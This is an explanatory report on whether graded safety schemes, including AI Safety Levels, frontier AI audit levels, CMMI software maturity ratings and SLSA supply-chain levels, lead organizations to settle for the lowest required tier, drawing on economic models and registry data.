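# Do tiered AI safety levels encourage organizations to settle for the lowest tier?

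## How graded levels work and what settling for the minimum would look like

A tiered scheme sorts organizations, products or systems into levels, each with stricter requirements than the one below. Such schemes are common in engineering, security and environmental policy. Buildings earn Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum grades under LEED, software organizations hold maturity levels from 1 to 5, and household appliances in the European Union carry energy labels from A to G. The alternative is a binary label with a single threshold, such as the FSC mark for forest products.

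AI developers began adopting graded levels in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ties sets of safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These would grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit of a leading AI company.

The usual argument for tiers in AI policy is proportionality, meaning that systems that could do the most harm should face heavy obligations and the rest should face light ones. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, endorsed tiers on that ground in *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024). The document also describes a "baseline plus" proposal, in which every system meets the same minimum requirements and riskier systems meet additional ones.

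Proportionality does not determine how organizations will behave once the tiers exist. Low tiers may give them a manageable starting point, from which experience and competition lead them to higher tiers. But organizations that could do more may also stay at a low tier because it still looks respectable.

### What fixes an organization's level

In a voluntary scheme, the organization chooses its own tier. For example, a property developer who wants a green-building plaque picks a grade, pays for the work and applies. The developer doesn't have to go above the lowest tier or seek a rating at all, so the choice depends on how much tenants and investors value the label compared with what it costs to earn.

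A buyer, a law or a government policy can take that choice away by requiring an organization to reach a certain tier to win a contract or stay within the rules. The required tier need not be the lowest. If a ministry bought software only from suppliers that had reached level 3 of 5, levels 1 and 2 would have little commercial use except as stages on the way to level 3.

In other schemes, the level depends on a judgement of hazard or capability. Car engineers first judge how dangerous a malfunction would be, then set the grade of the safety requirement accordingly. Several AI companies have committed to something similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, describes company protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and for mitigating those risks with security measures and deployment safeguards. A modest model that screens job applicants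 may be more hazardous than a very capable one that writes birthday poems, so NTIA treats tiers by risk and tiers by capability as separate designs. Under either design, a low level may be correct, so a weak model with light safeguards isn't evidence that a developer settled for the minimum. Checking for that requires examining the judgement behind the level, which the developer often makes itself.

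A tiered scheme can also exist before anyone has decided who needs which tier. Brundage and colleagues would make AAL-1 the minimum for all frontier AI and have the most advanced developers aim for AAL-2 soon, but they prescribe little else. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A company with no required tier therefore has a financial reason to choose the AAL-1 audit.

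### Four meanings of settling

Settling means staying at the lowest tier that brings the reward or avoids the penalty. People who complain about it can mean quite different things.

They may mean that most organizations are at the lowest tier. This pattern is the easiest to look for but probably the least informative, because it will also appear in a scheme's first year and in an old scheme whose lowest tier is already demanding.

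Settling for the minimum may mean that organizations gather at the required tier, wherever it lies on the scale. If buyers ask for level 3 and nearly every supplier holds level 3, few suppliers do more than buyers ask. Whether that is disappointing depends on how strict level 3 is. If a scheme records points as well as grades, the crowding can appear as bunching, an unusual concentration of scores at or just above a threshold. Researchers have measured bunching in green-building grades. *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels* (Ansink and Klapwijk, 2026) explains why buyers should care, using two hypothetical products with environmental scores of 0.18 and 0.22. A new cutoff at 0.20 puts the products in different tiers, and some consumers then pay a premium that the small difference does not justify. If firms aim for the cutoff without improving much, more products will differ in tier but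 barely in score.

A third complaint is that organizations do not move up to higher levels over time. Testing this requires data on the same organizations over several years, so a single year's figures cannot support or refute it.

The most serious complaint is that an organization's practice no longer matches the tier it claims. It may write its procedures for the assessor and ignore them afterwards. Self-assessment, a claim to meet a tier that no outside party has checked, makes this easier. Where the tier depends on a judgement of hazard, an organization may instead classify down, which means judging a hazard or capability to be lower than it is so that a less demanding tier applies. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia points to a less obvious way this can happen, in which a new definition produces a "low-risk" classification without reducing the risk.

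### Three kinds of ratchet

A ratchet is a process that moves practice to stricter tiers and makes falling back difficult. This can happen in three ways. Organizations can climb a fixed scale. A buyer or government can raise the tier it requires without changing the scale, so that last year's level is no longer enough to win the contract. Or the scheme's owner can make a tier's requirements stricter but keep its name, so that an organization that does nothing loses its grade at the next assessment.

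How hard it is for organizations to fall back matters as much as whether they move up. A company might reach level 3 for one tender and then let the rating lapse. Expiry dates, repeat assessments and continuing contract terms can all help prevent this. The protection against falling back is weaker if a government can lower the required tier as easily as it raised it.

Energy labels show why tightening a tier differs from adding a stricter tier on top. As appliances improved, the EU added grades above A, up to A+++, so an appliance could keep its A while better ones earned higher grades. In 2021, the EU rescaled the labels to A to G. In experiments by Hille and Wüstenhagen, described in Sustainable Brands' *How to Design Eco-Labels to Influence Consumers*, a tightened A to G scale had over 10 percent more influence on consumers' choices than a scale with the plus grades. A procurement office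 with a written specification may respond differently than those shoppers did.

### Two firms and a low tier

An example with invented numbers shows how a low tier can raise safety practice at one firm and lower it at another. A label is worth 2 to a firm at tier 1 and 3.5 at tier 2. Firm X is good at safety work, so complying costs it 1 at tier 1 and 3 at tier 2. Firm Y's costs are 1.5 at tier 1 and 5 at tier 2. Each firm picks the option that leaves it the most after costs, and a firm with no label gets 0.

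| Situation | Firm X chooses | Firm Y chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Only tier 2 exists | Tier 2 (net 0.5) | No label (net 0) |
| The scheme adds tier 1 | Tier 1 (net 1) | Tier 1 (net 0.5) |
| A contract worth 4 requires at least tier 2 | Tier 2 (net 4.5) | Tier 2 (net 2.5) |
| The scheme adds tier 3 | Tier 2 (net 4.5) | Tier 2 (net 2.5) |

When only tier 2 exists, X joins and Y does nothing, because tier 2 would leave Y with a loss of 1.5. If tier 1 is added, Y joins at tier 1 and X drops down to it. With these numbers, making the tier 1 label less valuable does not help, because any value high enough for Y to join (above 1.5) is also high enough for X to drop. To keep X at tier 2, the scheme's owner would have to cut the tier 2 requirements until X could meet them for less than 2.5.

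The contract changes the result for both firms. X moves back up if the contract is worth more than 0.5, and Y if it is worth more than 2, so a contract worth 1 would have moved only X. In the last row, the tier 3 label is worth 4, and compliance costs X 8 and Y 10. Even with the contract, X would net 0 at tier 3 and Y would lose 2, so adding that tier has no effect here unless the firms have another reason to want it.

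The example covers a single decision, but the hopeful view of low tiers is that firms move up from them over time. Once X is at tier 1, tier 2 costs it another 2 and brings another 1.5 in label value. If working at tier 1 teaches X enough to cut that extra cost by more than 0.5, X will move up without any contract. Y would need a saving of more than 2. The hopeful view therefore depends on practice at one tier making the next substantially cheaper, which may be true for only some of the firms in a scheme.

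The example also assumes honest compliance. Suppose Y could get the tier 2 label through paperwork alone, at a cost of 2. With the contract in place, Y would then net 5.5, compared with 2.5 if it did the work. A requirement strong enough to move organizations up a tier also makes an unearned label more valuable, so a good deal depends on who checks compliance.

### When a low tier is worth having

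Adding tier 1 replaced one firm at tier 2 with two firms at tier 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many firms are like X and how many are like Y. Fischer and Lyon (2016) worked this out in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* for a market of many small producers, some with low costs of environmental improvement and some with high costs. Customers in this market cannot observe environmental quality even after using the product.

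Let T be the toughest standard that the low-cost firms could meet without losing money if it were the only one on offer. Once there is a basic tier of stringency s, the ambitious tier can be no stricter than T − s, or the low-cost firms will switch to the basic one. If T is 10 and the basic tier is set at 3, the ambitious tier can be at most 7. With 40 low-cost and 60 high-cost firms, the two tiers produce 40 × 7 + 60 × 3 = 460 units of improvement, compared with 400 from an ambitious tier alone, set at 10. With 60 low-cost and 40 high-cost firms, they produce 540, compared with 600. An environmental group that wants the largest total should therefore add a basic tier only when high-cost firms are the majority.

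In the published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), Fischer and Lyon state the condition more generally: several tiers suit a market where many producers have high costs and costs vary substantially. In *Eco-design of eco-labels with coarse grades*, Nadar and Ertürk (2020) reach a compatible result for two competing firms. They find that several grades can protect the environment better than one, but only when the firms' costs or supplies differ in particular ways.

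The strength of the bottom tier also depends on who runs the scheme. In Fischer and Lyon's model, an industry association tries to maximize its members' total profit. When it offers a basic tier, it sets the standard lower than the high-cost firms would choose for their own profit, because a weaker basic product competes less with the ambitious one. The bottom tier of an industry scheme can therefore be weak for reasons unrelated to helping laggards start. This result depends on firms having different costs. Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, find that industry sponsors are indifferent to the number of grades. Fischer and Lyon attribute the disagreement to Li and van 't Veld's assumption that all firms have the same marginal cost.

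In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) makes a case for merging the lowest levels of a scale. Labels inform an audience, but they also give people a reason to seek a higher label, so each boundary between two labels adds to the scale's total cost. In his model, that cost is the sum, over all boundaries, of L(qⱼ) × [b(mⱼ₊₁) − b(mⱼ)]. The bracket is the increase in private benefit from one label to the next. L, which Whitmeyer calls mimicry pressure, reflects the effort that everyone above the boundary must spend so that those below do not find imitation worthwhile. L falls to zero at the top of the scale. If a scale certifies every difference exactly, merging a small group at the bottom into a free default label loses little information, because the group's members are nearly alike, and spares everyone above them some effort.

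The argument applies only partly to safety levels. In Whitmeyer's model, quality is fixed in advance and effort only proves it. An organization that climbs a security scale may spend its money on backups and access controls, which are the purpose of the scheme. The saving he identifies is real for audit fees and paperwork, but spending less on the safety work itself would be a loss.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

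In the two-firm example, a list of label holders compiled after tier 1 opens shows both firms at tier 1. It doesn't show that one moved up from nothing while the other dropped from tier 2. To determine whether a tier raises or lowers safety practice, a researcher needs to know what each organization did before the tier existed, or what similar organizations did where it was unavailable.

Changes in the required tier are useful for the same reason. If suppliers move up after a buyer raises its requirement, while comparable firms that do not sell to that buyer stay where they were, the requirement is the likely cause. If organizations move up although no requirement has changed, learning or competition becomes a more likely explanation. Both tests need records of the same organizations over time, including those that drop out. Raw scores also help, because a grade does not show whether an organization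 cleared the threshold by one point or by twenty.

Evidence about practice has to come from sources other than the label, such as inspections, incident records and product tests. Inspections vary in what they can detect. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's own statements and cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. An AAL-2 audit takes months and can detect such gaps in the areas it examines. A direct test for classifying down would have a second team rate the same hazards without seeing the developer's ratings. If the developer were classifying down, its ratings would be consistently lower than the second team's, whereas honest disagreement should go in both directions.

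Most of the available figures come instead from registries, the lists that scheme owners keep of who holds which level. These figures are misleading because organizations choose whether to seek certification. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models how large the distortion can be. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each organization knows its own quality, and applying for certification costs 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only organizations with quality of 0.8 or more apply, so the registry shows an average of 0.9 when the population's true average is 0.5. If the certifier instead uses a simple pass mark at 0.5, every organization above the mark applies, because passing raises the public's estimate of its quality from 0.25 to 0.75, a gain that exceeds the cost. The average squared error in the public's estimates is then about half as large, 0.021 rather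 than 0.043, although the certifier publishes less about each applicant.

That is an argument for coarse tiers, at least where certification is voluntary. But with a pass mark, the public learns just as little about the weakest organizations. Those that would fail know it and don't apply, so no failures appear, and the public cannot distinguish them from organizations that stayed away for other reasons. Real registries also lack many capable organizations that have no use for the label.

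Software maturity ratings come from appraisals, which are formal assessments by trained assessors. The Software Engineering Institute warned in its *Process Maturity Profile* (2005) that its figures covered only the appraisals reported to it and could not represent all organizations using the model. Of the 782 organizations in the profile, 74 had gone through a repeat appraisal, so there was no evidence of whether the other 708 had moved up or down. An "organization" could also be a single business unit, so a company could submit only its best one. Two decades later, levels 1, 2 and 4 together made up 1 percent of the 2025 appraisals in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026). That figure covers only organizations that sought a rating, so it is very little evidence of how many software firms work at level 1.

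## Software maturity levels: the CMM and CMMI

The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) is a five-level scale for how well an organization manages software development. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it with funding from the US Department of Defense. The department bought a lot of custom software, much of it late and over budget, and wanted a way to judge contractors before hiring them. The SEI (1987) began with a questionnaire on how contractors managed staff and resources, how they ran the development process and what tools they used.

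In the early 2000s, the SEI replaced the software CMM with CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration), which kept the five levels and extended them to systems engineering and other work. ISACA, an IT professional association, has owned CMMI since 2016, and its CMMI Institute is preparing a version for AI.

### The five levels and the appraisal

At Level 1 (Initial), projects improvise. At Level 2 (Managed), each project plans and tracks its work, manages its requirements and controls changes. At Level 3 (Defined), the whole organization has standard processes, which each project adapts to its needs. At Level 4 (Quantitatively Managed), the organization uses statistics to predict and control how its important processes perform. At Level 5 (Optimizing), it also traces defects to their causes and introduces improvements systematically. The levels are cumulative, so an organization at Level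 3 must also do everything Level 2 requires.

The steps between maturity levels differ in size. In the version of CMMI that the Software Engineering Institute profiled in 2005, Level 2 covered seven areas of work and Level 3 added about a dozen more, but Levels 4 and 5 added only two each.

An organization that wants a rating chooses which level to aim for and which part of the organization to have appraised. A trained team then reads project documents, interviews staff and judges whether a sample of projects meets the requirements. Only the most rigorous kind of appraisal, Class A, produces an official level, according to CMMI Institute's *Introduction to CMMI Appraisals*. The SEI authorized the lead appraisers but did not certify their results.

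### How Level 3 became the required tier

The Pentagon's preference for Level 3 dates from a memo that Jacques Gansler, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, signed on October 26, 1999. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) reprints it in full. Gansler ordered an evaluation of every contractor that would develop or upgrade software for an ACAT I program, the department's category for its largest purchases. He called full compliance with Level 3, or its equivalent in another approved method, "the Department's goal." A contractor below Level 3 could still get the work if the program manager approved a detailed plan to fix its deficiencies. The evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work, and Gansler encouraged programs to reuse results up to two years old.

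The policy therefore required the evaluation but not Level 3. Route Fifty's August 2002 news report, *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims*, is consistent with this. It described a requirement that bidders on major systems have "CMM Level 3 equivalence" or provide a risk-mitigation plan. By then the department had put Gansler's policy into DoD 5000.2-R, its mandatory procedures for major programs.

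The rule lasted three years, until October 30, 2002, when the deputy secretary of defense cancelled 5000.2-R along with the department's other main acquisition rules. In *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition*, the Pentagon software official Jarzombek (2002) explained that the interim guidance that followed contained nothing explicit about process maturity. The department still wanted independent appraisals as a source of information, but it did not want to make contractors use a specific model, and programs could consider a bidder regardless of its appraisal results. Jarzombek thought department policy was unlikely to name any model.

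*Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, a 2007 paper by a group of defense officials and analysts, Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, said that the department had no policy requiring any CMMI level, but that many programs were asking for levels in their requests for proposals anyway. This does not contradict the 1999 memo, because Gansler's rule had named the older CMM, had treated Level 3 as a goal and had lapsed in 2002. Individual program offices could be stricter than Gansler, because a request for proposals that makes Level 3 a condition leaves no room for a risk-mitigation plan.

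ISACA still offers buyers sample wording for such conditions. In one example, the supplier must reach Level 3 by the time the contract is awarded. In another, the main contractor must maintain a Level 5 rating, and its subcontractors at least Level 3, throughout the contract.

Jarzombek gave two reasons for choosing Level 3. The first was that new projects at a Level 3 organization can start from standard processes instead of inventing their own. The second was data from several companies, in which projects below Level 3 normally overran their budgets and schedules, while those at Level 3 or above came closer to plan. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the processes, since well-run companies are probably more likely to seek high levels.

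A buyer can also ask for too much. CIO's *The firm behind Healthcare.gov had top-notch credentials* (2013) quotes Henry Friedman, head of a defense software company, on a military tender that required CMMI ratings in development, services and acquisition. He knew of only two organizations in the world with all three. The agency dropped the requirement after vendors complained.

### Where organizations ended up

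The SEI published profiles of the organizations that reported appraisals, and the CMMI Institute now publishes annual figures. The 2006 column below comes from the counts of US and non-US organizations in Software Engineering Institute (2006).

| Level | September 2005 (782 organizations) | September 2006 (1,377 organizations) | 2025 (5,120 appraisals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.9% | see note |
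| 2 | 34.1% | 33.3% | see note |
| 3 | 29.7% | 33.8% | 75% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 4.4% | see note |
| 5 | 19.2% | 18.2% | 24% |
| No level given | 9.6% | 8.4% | not listed |

Note: Levels 1, 2 and 4 together made up 1% of appraisals in 2025.

The two columns count appraisals differently. The SEI counted each organization once, at its most recent appraisal since April 2002, while the 2025 figures cover a single year's appraisals. An organization that earned Level 2 in 2003 and was never appraised again would still appear in the 2005 profile, but its modern equivalent would drop out of the figures after a year. This difference could explain some of the decline in Level 2, but probably not a fall from a third to almost nothing.

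The figures cover only organizations that sought a rating, so the concentration at Level 3 is more informative than the near-absence of Level 1. The Pentagon chose Level 3 in 1999, and buyers still name it in contract clauses. Organizations have gathered at a required tier in the middle of the scale.

The 2005 profile offers a rough check on whether the requirement was responsible. Among military and government contractors, 36.3 percent were at Level 3 and 30.2 percent at Level 2. Commercial and in-house organizations showed the reverse, with 28.4 percent at Level 3 and 35.1 percent at Level 2. This is consistent with defense buyers pushing their suppliers up to Level 3. The buyers do not seem to have pushed suppliers further, since only 16.9 percent of contractors were at Level 5, compared with 21.4 percent of commercial organizations. But the two groups differed in other ways, and a single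 profile cannot show what the contractors would have done without the requirement.

#### China's share

China's growing share of appraisals complicates any comparison of the worldwide distribution over time. China accounted for 62 of the 868 appraisals behind the 2005 profile, or 7 percent. In 2025, according to the CMMI Institute, it supplied 79.4 percent of appraised units, while the United States supplied 9.5 percent and India 6.8 percent.

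Still, China cannot explain the disappearance of Level 2. Levels 1, 2 and 4 together accounted for only about 50 appraisals worldwide in 2025, and more than 1,000 appraised units were outside China. Even if all 50 appraisals were outside China, the three levels would make up well under 10 percent of the units there. The figures do not show whether the split between Levels 3 and 5 is similar inside and outside China.

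The CMMI Institute reports that Chinese appraisals grew by 9 percent in 2025 but does not explain the demand. If Chinese tenders or subsidies reward Level 3, the crowding at that level would be another case of organizations stopping at the level that is rewarded. If firms use appraisals mainly to improve their work, the 75 percent figure could instead mean that Level 3 is enough for most of them.

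In the United States, the link to government contracts is clearer. US appraisals fell in 2025, and the CMMI Institute attributes the decline mainly to the disruption of federal operations and contracting by the Department of Government Efficiency and the government shutdown. ISACA, which has an interest in selling appraisals, maintains that organizations keep up their CMMI programs for competitive advantage after a contract requirement expires, but it gives no figures. The US decline suggests that at least some firms stop paying for appraisals when federal work declines.

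#### The gap at Level 4

Level 4 is almost empty in every column. If organizations climbed one level at a time to improve their work, a steady share of them should be at Level 4. Its emptiness suggests that they aim for a level that buyers recognize, and ISACA's sample contract clauses name Levels 3 and 5 but not Level 4. Another reason may be that Level 5 added only two areas of work to Level 4, so organizations that had done the statistical groundwork may have found it sensible to continue to Level 5 before being appraised.

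There is some direct evidence that organizations move up the levels. Carnegie Mellon University (2005) compared the first and latest ratings of 86 organizations appraised more than once. The number at Level 5 rose from 6 (7 percent) to 31 (36 percent) in about three and a half years.

These organizations were unusual, though. Ratings did not expire at the time, so an organization content with its level had little reason to pay for another appraisal. The 86 therefore probably included most of the organizations that moved up and few of those that had settled. Their results show that organizations could move up from a lower level, but not how common this was.

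### What Level 3 was worth to Indian vendors

India's software exporters sold to distant customers who could not easily judge their work. In *To CMM or Not to CMM?*, Gao and Gopal (2007) studied which of these exporters sought a Level 3 rating and what they gained from it. They followed 66 vendors, which together made up about 65 percent of India's exports of IT services, from 1997 to 2002. They had cost data for 44 of the vendors.

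Gao and Gopal treated Level 3 as the first level worth studying because Indian firms often did not report Levels 1 and 2. Many of these firms already had an ISO 9001 quality certificate, which experts considered roughly equivalent to Level 2, so customers would have learned little new from a Level 2 rating. Earlier research they cite put the average time from Level 2 to Level 3 at 24 months and the median cost at $1,375 per engineer, although Indian firms tended to move faster.

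About 65 percent of the vendors earned a rating of Level 3 or higher during the study. Firms with higher exports or lower costs relative to sales were more likely to do so. Competition mattered even more, as an increase of one standard deviation in the share of rated competitors raised a firm's propensity to seek Level 3 by 27.6 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for a similar increase in its exports.

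Gao and Gopal compared each firm's exports and costs before and after its rating, adjusting for size, age and industry trends. Exports rose in the year after certification. Their most conservative estimate of the effect is 0.235, which they translate into about 1.25 million rupees, a negligible gain for firms whose exports averaged 1,854 million rupees. But the size of the other coefficients suggests that the model used the logarithm of exports, in which case the gain is about 26 percent. Either way, the estimate is imprecise and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

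The boost to export growth was also brief. In a separate test of year-to-year changes, the rating had no significant effect on growth in the second year, so exports rose to a higher level but then grew no faster than they would have without the rating.

The evidence on costs is weaker still. Operating costs averaged 85 percent of sales, and in the main models they fell by 4 to 7 percentage points after certification. The reduction disappeared when Gao and Gopal used data on 38 firms in 2000 to adjust for the possibility that firms seeking a rating already differed from the rest. The measure also divides costs by sales, so a firm that only raised its prices after certification would look more efficient. The later journal version, *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, found that exports improved significantly but cost structure did not, and concluded that the rating worked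 mainly as a signal to customers.

The processes may still have been real. Firms that already worked well may have paid for proof of it, and the study didn't directly measure software quality. But if most of a rating's value comes from informing customers about the firm, a firm can get that value and stop. It has less reason to climb further than if each level made its work noticeably cheaper.

Competition may still push firms to seek higher levels. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, a later study of the same industry, found that a rating brought larger export gains when fewer of a vendor's competitors had one. Together with the earlier result on rated competitors, this suggests that firms followed their rivals to Level 3 even as the rating became less effective at distinguishing them. Level 5 would then be an obvious way to stand out again. That could help explain why 24 percent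 of appraisals in 2025 were at Level 5, although neither study tested whether firms sought Level 5 for this reason.

No vendor in the panel of 66 lost its rating, but this offers limited reassurance because ratings did not expire at that time.

### When suppliers worked below their rating

Doubts about the ratings were public by 2002. In that year's SEI list, 86 organizations reported holding Level 5, up from one in 1993, but the SEI did not vouch for the claims. Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official who had moved to a large defense contractor, told a software conference that nearly every big contractor had at least one organization at Level 4 or above. He said most defense software nevertheless came from less mature units, mainly because program managers did not demand Level 3 from the part of the company that would build it.

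Gansler's memo had demanded that, and Jarzombek's survey of the largest programs found that they had followed the policy. The two accounts are compatible because the policy covered only the largest programs. Route Fifty reported Mosemann's complaint that it excluded typical defense IT projects of around $100 million.

In *Maintain control*, an editorial for government technology buyers, Temin (2002) recommended asking vendors when they had earned their rating, how they maintained it, and whether the developers responsible for it still worked there and would work on the project. A rating describes what a group of people did at one time, and the vendor may assign a different group to the contract.

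Five years later, defense officials confirmed many of these suspicions. Schaeffer and colleagues described inquiries that began with an industry workshop in 2005 and continued with a government review in 2006. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the department's suppliers, then collected data from its own staff and confirmed that suppliers were working at lower levels than they had achieved in formal appraisals. Some did not use their appraised processes on new projects, or applied them inconsistently after winning the contract.

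The appraisals did not always sample projects from across the organization that received the rating, and some appraisers lacked adequate training. The requirements for Levels 4 and 5 were also vague enough that some organizations applied statistical management to only a single subprocess, which might have little value to the business. These organizations settled for doing as little as possible while holding one of the highest ratings, which a table of levels cannot show.

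Schaeffer and colleagues did not report how many suppliers fell short or by how much. Their account is still credible because the department sponsored CMMI, so officials had little to gain from exaggerating its problems. It is good evidence that some suppliers' practices did not match their ratings and that the problem was serious enough to prompt a reform, but not that most ratings were meaningless.

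### The repairs and whether they worked

The sponsors responded with CMMI version 1.2 and new rules for appraisals, which came into force in 2006 and 2007.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Ratings never expired | A rating lasts at most three years |
| An organization's own employee could lead the appraisal and grant the level | The lead appraiser must come from outside, although other team members need not |
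| Buyers often could not tell which part of a company held the rating | A disclosure statement lists the units and projects covered and the percentage of projects sampled |
| Some organizations delayed using their standard processes on new projects | Projects must use the standard processes from the start |
| Organizations could reach Levels 4 and 5 with processes of little importance | The lead appraiser must verify that the chosen processes serve business objectives |
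| Buyers could not easily verify a claimed level | The SEI reviews results before an organization can announce them, and defense contractors must post their disclosure statements online |

The officials also recommended using a profile with a separate rating for each area of work rather than relying on the single number, because a buyer who needs good testing, for example, can then see how well a supplier tests.

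These changes were the kind of ratchet in which a scheme's owner makes a level stricter but keeps its name. The SEI retired version 1.1 at the end of August 2007, so every later appraisal had to use the new requirements. Ratings now expired after three years, so an organization could no longer earn Level 3 once and advertise it indefinitely.

It is harder to establish that practice improved. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the integrity of the model and its appraisals had improved significantly, but they wrote in the summer of 2007, before version 1.1 was retired, so they were describing better rules rather than measured results. The SEI did enforce the rules to some extent. *CMMI Status and Future*, a set of slides by its CMMI program manager (Young, 2011), shows that it audited or reviewed appraisals every year from 2007 to 2011.

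High ratings became rarer, which may be a sign of success. The blog post *Is Achieving CMMI High Maturity Tougher Now?* (2010) examines the SEI's profiles from March 2005 to September 2009 and finds a clear decline in the share of organizations at Levels 4 and 5, which it attributes to the changes in CMMI and its appraisal method.

However, the appraised units were also getting smaller. In 2005, only 2.6 percent of units with 25 or fewer people held Level 5, compared with 52.8 percent of those with 1,001 to 2,000 people. Units with up to 100 people then grew from 40.5 percent of the total in 2005 to 66.3 percent in 2011, according to Young. Even if units of each size had continued to hold Level 5 at the 2005 rate, the shift toward smaller units would have reduced the overall Level 5 share from 19.2 percent to about 12 percent. The stricter rules may have contributed to the decline, but it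 would probably have happened without them.

*CMMI Status and Future* (Young, 2012) reports that the number of appraisals rose from 1,029 in 2007 to 1,346 in 2011. These counts do not separate renewals from first appraisals, so they cannot show how many organizations kept their ratings when they were due for reappraisal.

Young also wanted appraisals to include performance reporting. Organizations must now report their business objectives and results, and appraisal teams check them. The CMMI Institute counted 83,379 objectives in appraisals from 2020 to 2025 and found that organizations had achieved 88 percent of them. Defect density, the number of defects relative to the size of the software, fell by an average of 22 percent where organizations had targeted it. These figures come closer than a maturity level to being evidence of real practice. But organizations choose their own objectives,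 and the figures include no comparison with similar firms that did not use CMMI. They also do not show whether Level 5 organizations perform better than Level 3 organizations.

ISACA, which owns the scheme, is still concerned about at least one of the old problems. In its 2025 handbook, it warns buyers that a company's rating may belong to an unrelated part of the company, and it suggests contract wording that rules this out. Buyers who read the fuller disclosure statements can now find such a mismatch more easily. The best test of the reforms would be to repeat the Defense Contract Management Agency's comparison of ratings with performance and, this time, publish the numbers.

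### A Level 5 contractor and Healthcare.gov

Even an accurate rating doesn't guarantee a successful project. CGI Federal was the lead contractor for Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. The company reached Level 5 for software development in 2012, and CIO reported that only nine US companies had done so before it. The website's launch in the autumn of 2013 went badly enough that the government brought in help from Google, Red Hat and Oracle. That November, an official at the agency in charge told Congress that 30 to 40 percent of the system did not yet exist.

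Requirements had changed late in development, warnings had gone unheeded and time for testing had run short. CMMI's processes are meant to prevent all of these problems. CIO found that nobody had blamed the failure on the rating. The contractor's rating also did not cover the agency that managed the project. Mosemann had warned in 2002 about program offices with little knowledge of software overseeing contractors at Level 3 or 4.

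Joel Basgall, the head of a software company that had built private health insurance exchanges, argued more broadly that CMMI measures whether a company has defined and managed its process, not how good the process is. Supporters can reply that Healthcare.gov went wrong because people departed from sound processes. But as CIO pointed out, defenders tend to blame management when a CMMI project fails, while CMMI may get the credit when one succeeds. Individual projects are therefore poor evidence for or against the ratings.

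## Software supply-chain levels: SLSA

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of graded requirements that protect software from tampering between the source code and the user. A group of companies introduced it in 2021, and it now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A SLSA level covers a single piece of software, such as one release of a library, rather than an organization or one of its units, as a CMMI rating does. A company can therefore ship one product at Level 3 and another at Level 0.

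### Tampering between the code and the user

Most programs contain packages that other people publish on public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source package, but users install a separate file that someone built from that code and uploaded. If an attacker changes only that file, reviewing the source code won't reveal the attack.

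The current SLSA specification, version 1.2, gives two well-known attacks as examples. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over the platform that built the software and added malicious behavior to every build. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the real one.

SLSA's main defense is provenance, a record of how, where and from what source a piece of software was built. Before installing a file, a user or an automatic tool can check that its provenance matches what is expected, such as a build from the project's official repository, and reject the file if it doesn't. This check would have exposed the Codecov upload. Provenance does not protect against badly written code or a producer who is malicious from the start. A program's level also doesn't cover its dependencies, so software at Level 3 can contain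 packages at Level 0.

### What each build level stops

| Build level | Requirement | What it stops | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Any tampering |
| 1 | The build platform produces provenance automatically, but it may be unsigned or incomplete | Release mistakes, such as building from code that is not in the official repository | Anyone who forges the provenance |
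| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | An attack on the build itself, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the project's build steps | Tampering during the build | A flaw in the platform that most attackers could not exploit |

Suppose an attacker has stolen a maintainer's password. If the package is at Level 1, the attacker can upload a malicious file with a made-up provenance record, because nothing ties the record to a real build. The specification calls Level 1 provenance "trivial to bypass or forge." At Level 2, the record needs the hosted platform's signature, which the attacker lacks. But an attacker who can also change the project's build steps may be able to misuse the platform's signing key, since only Level 3 requires the platform to keep the key inaccessible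 to those steps.

Level 1 still helps a company trace a release back to its code and list the platforms that build its software. The specification recommends it to projects that want quick benefits without changing how they work, and Level 2 to projects that are waiting for their build platform to be hardened. Level 3 is meant for most software releases, so a project that stays at Level 1 is usually below the level intended for it.

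A SLSA level protects people only if someone checks the provenance. The 2021 draft explained how to produce provenance but not how to verify it, and version 1.0 added that guidance. The code-hosting company GitHub offers attestations, which are signed statements that contain a build's provenance. Its documentation, *Artifact attestations*, warns that generating them brings no security benefit by itself.

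### Why version 1.0 dropped Level 4

The 2021 draft had a single series of four levels. SLSA's *Security levels*, an overview page from that period, called Level 4 "the ideal end state." Level 4 required two people to review every change and required hermetic builds, which have no network access and use only inputs declared in advance. The page also told producers of low-risk software that they could stop when they were comfortable, so the designers never expected every project to reach Level 4.

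Lock (2022), in *1.0 proposal and next steps*, suggested leaving Level 4 out of the first stable release so that the specification could be labeled 1.0 to show it was ready for adoption. SLSA 1.0 came out in April 2023, and its release notes described it as "less ambitious" than the draft. It deferred Level 4 and the source code requirements. The stated reason was that these parts would probably have needed incompatible changes later, and a small, stable specification served early adopters better.

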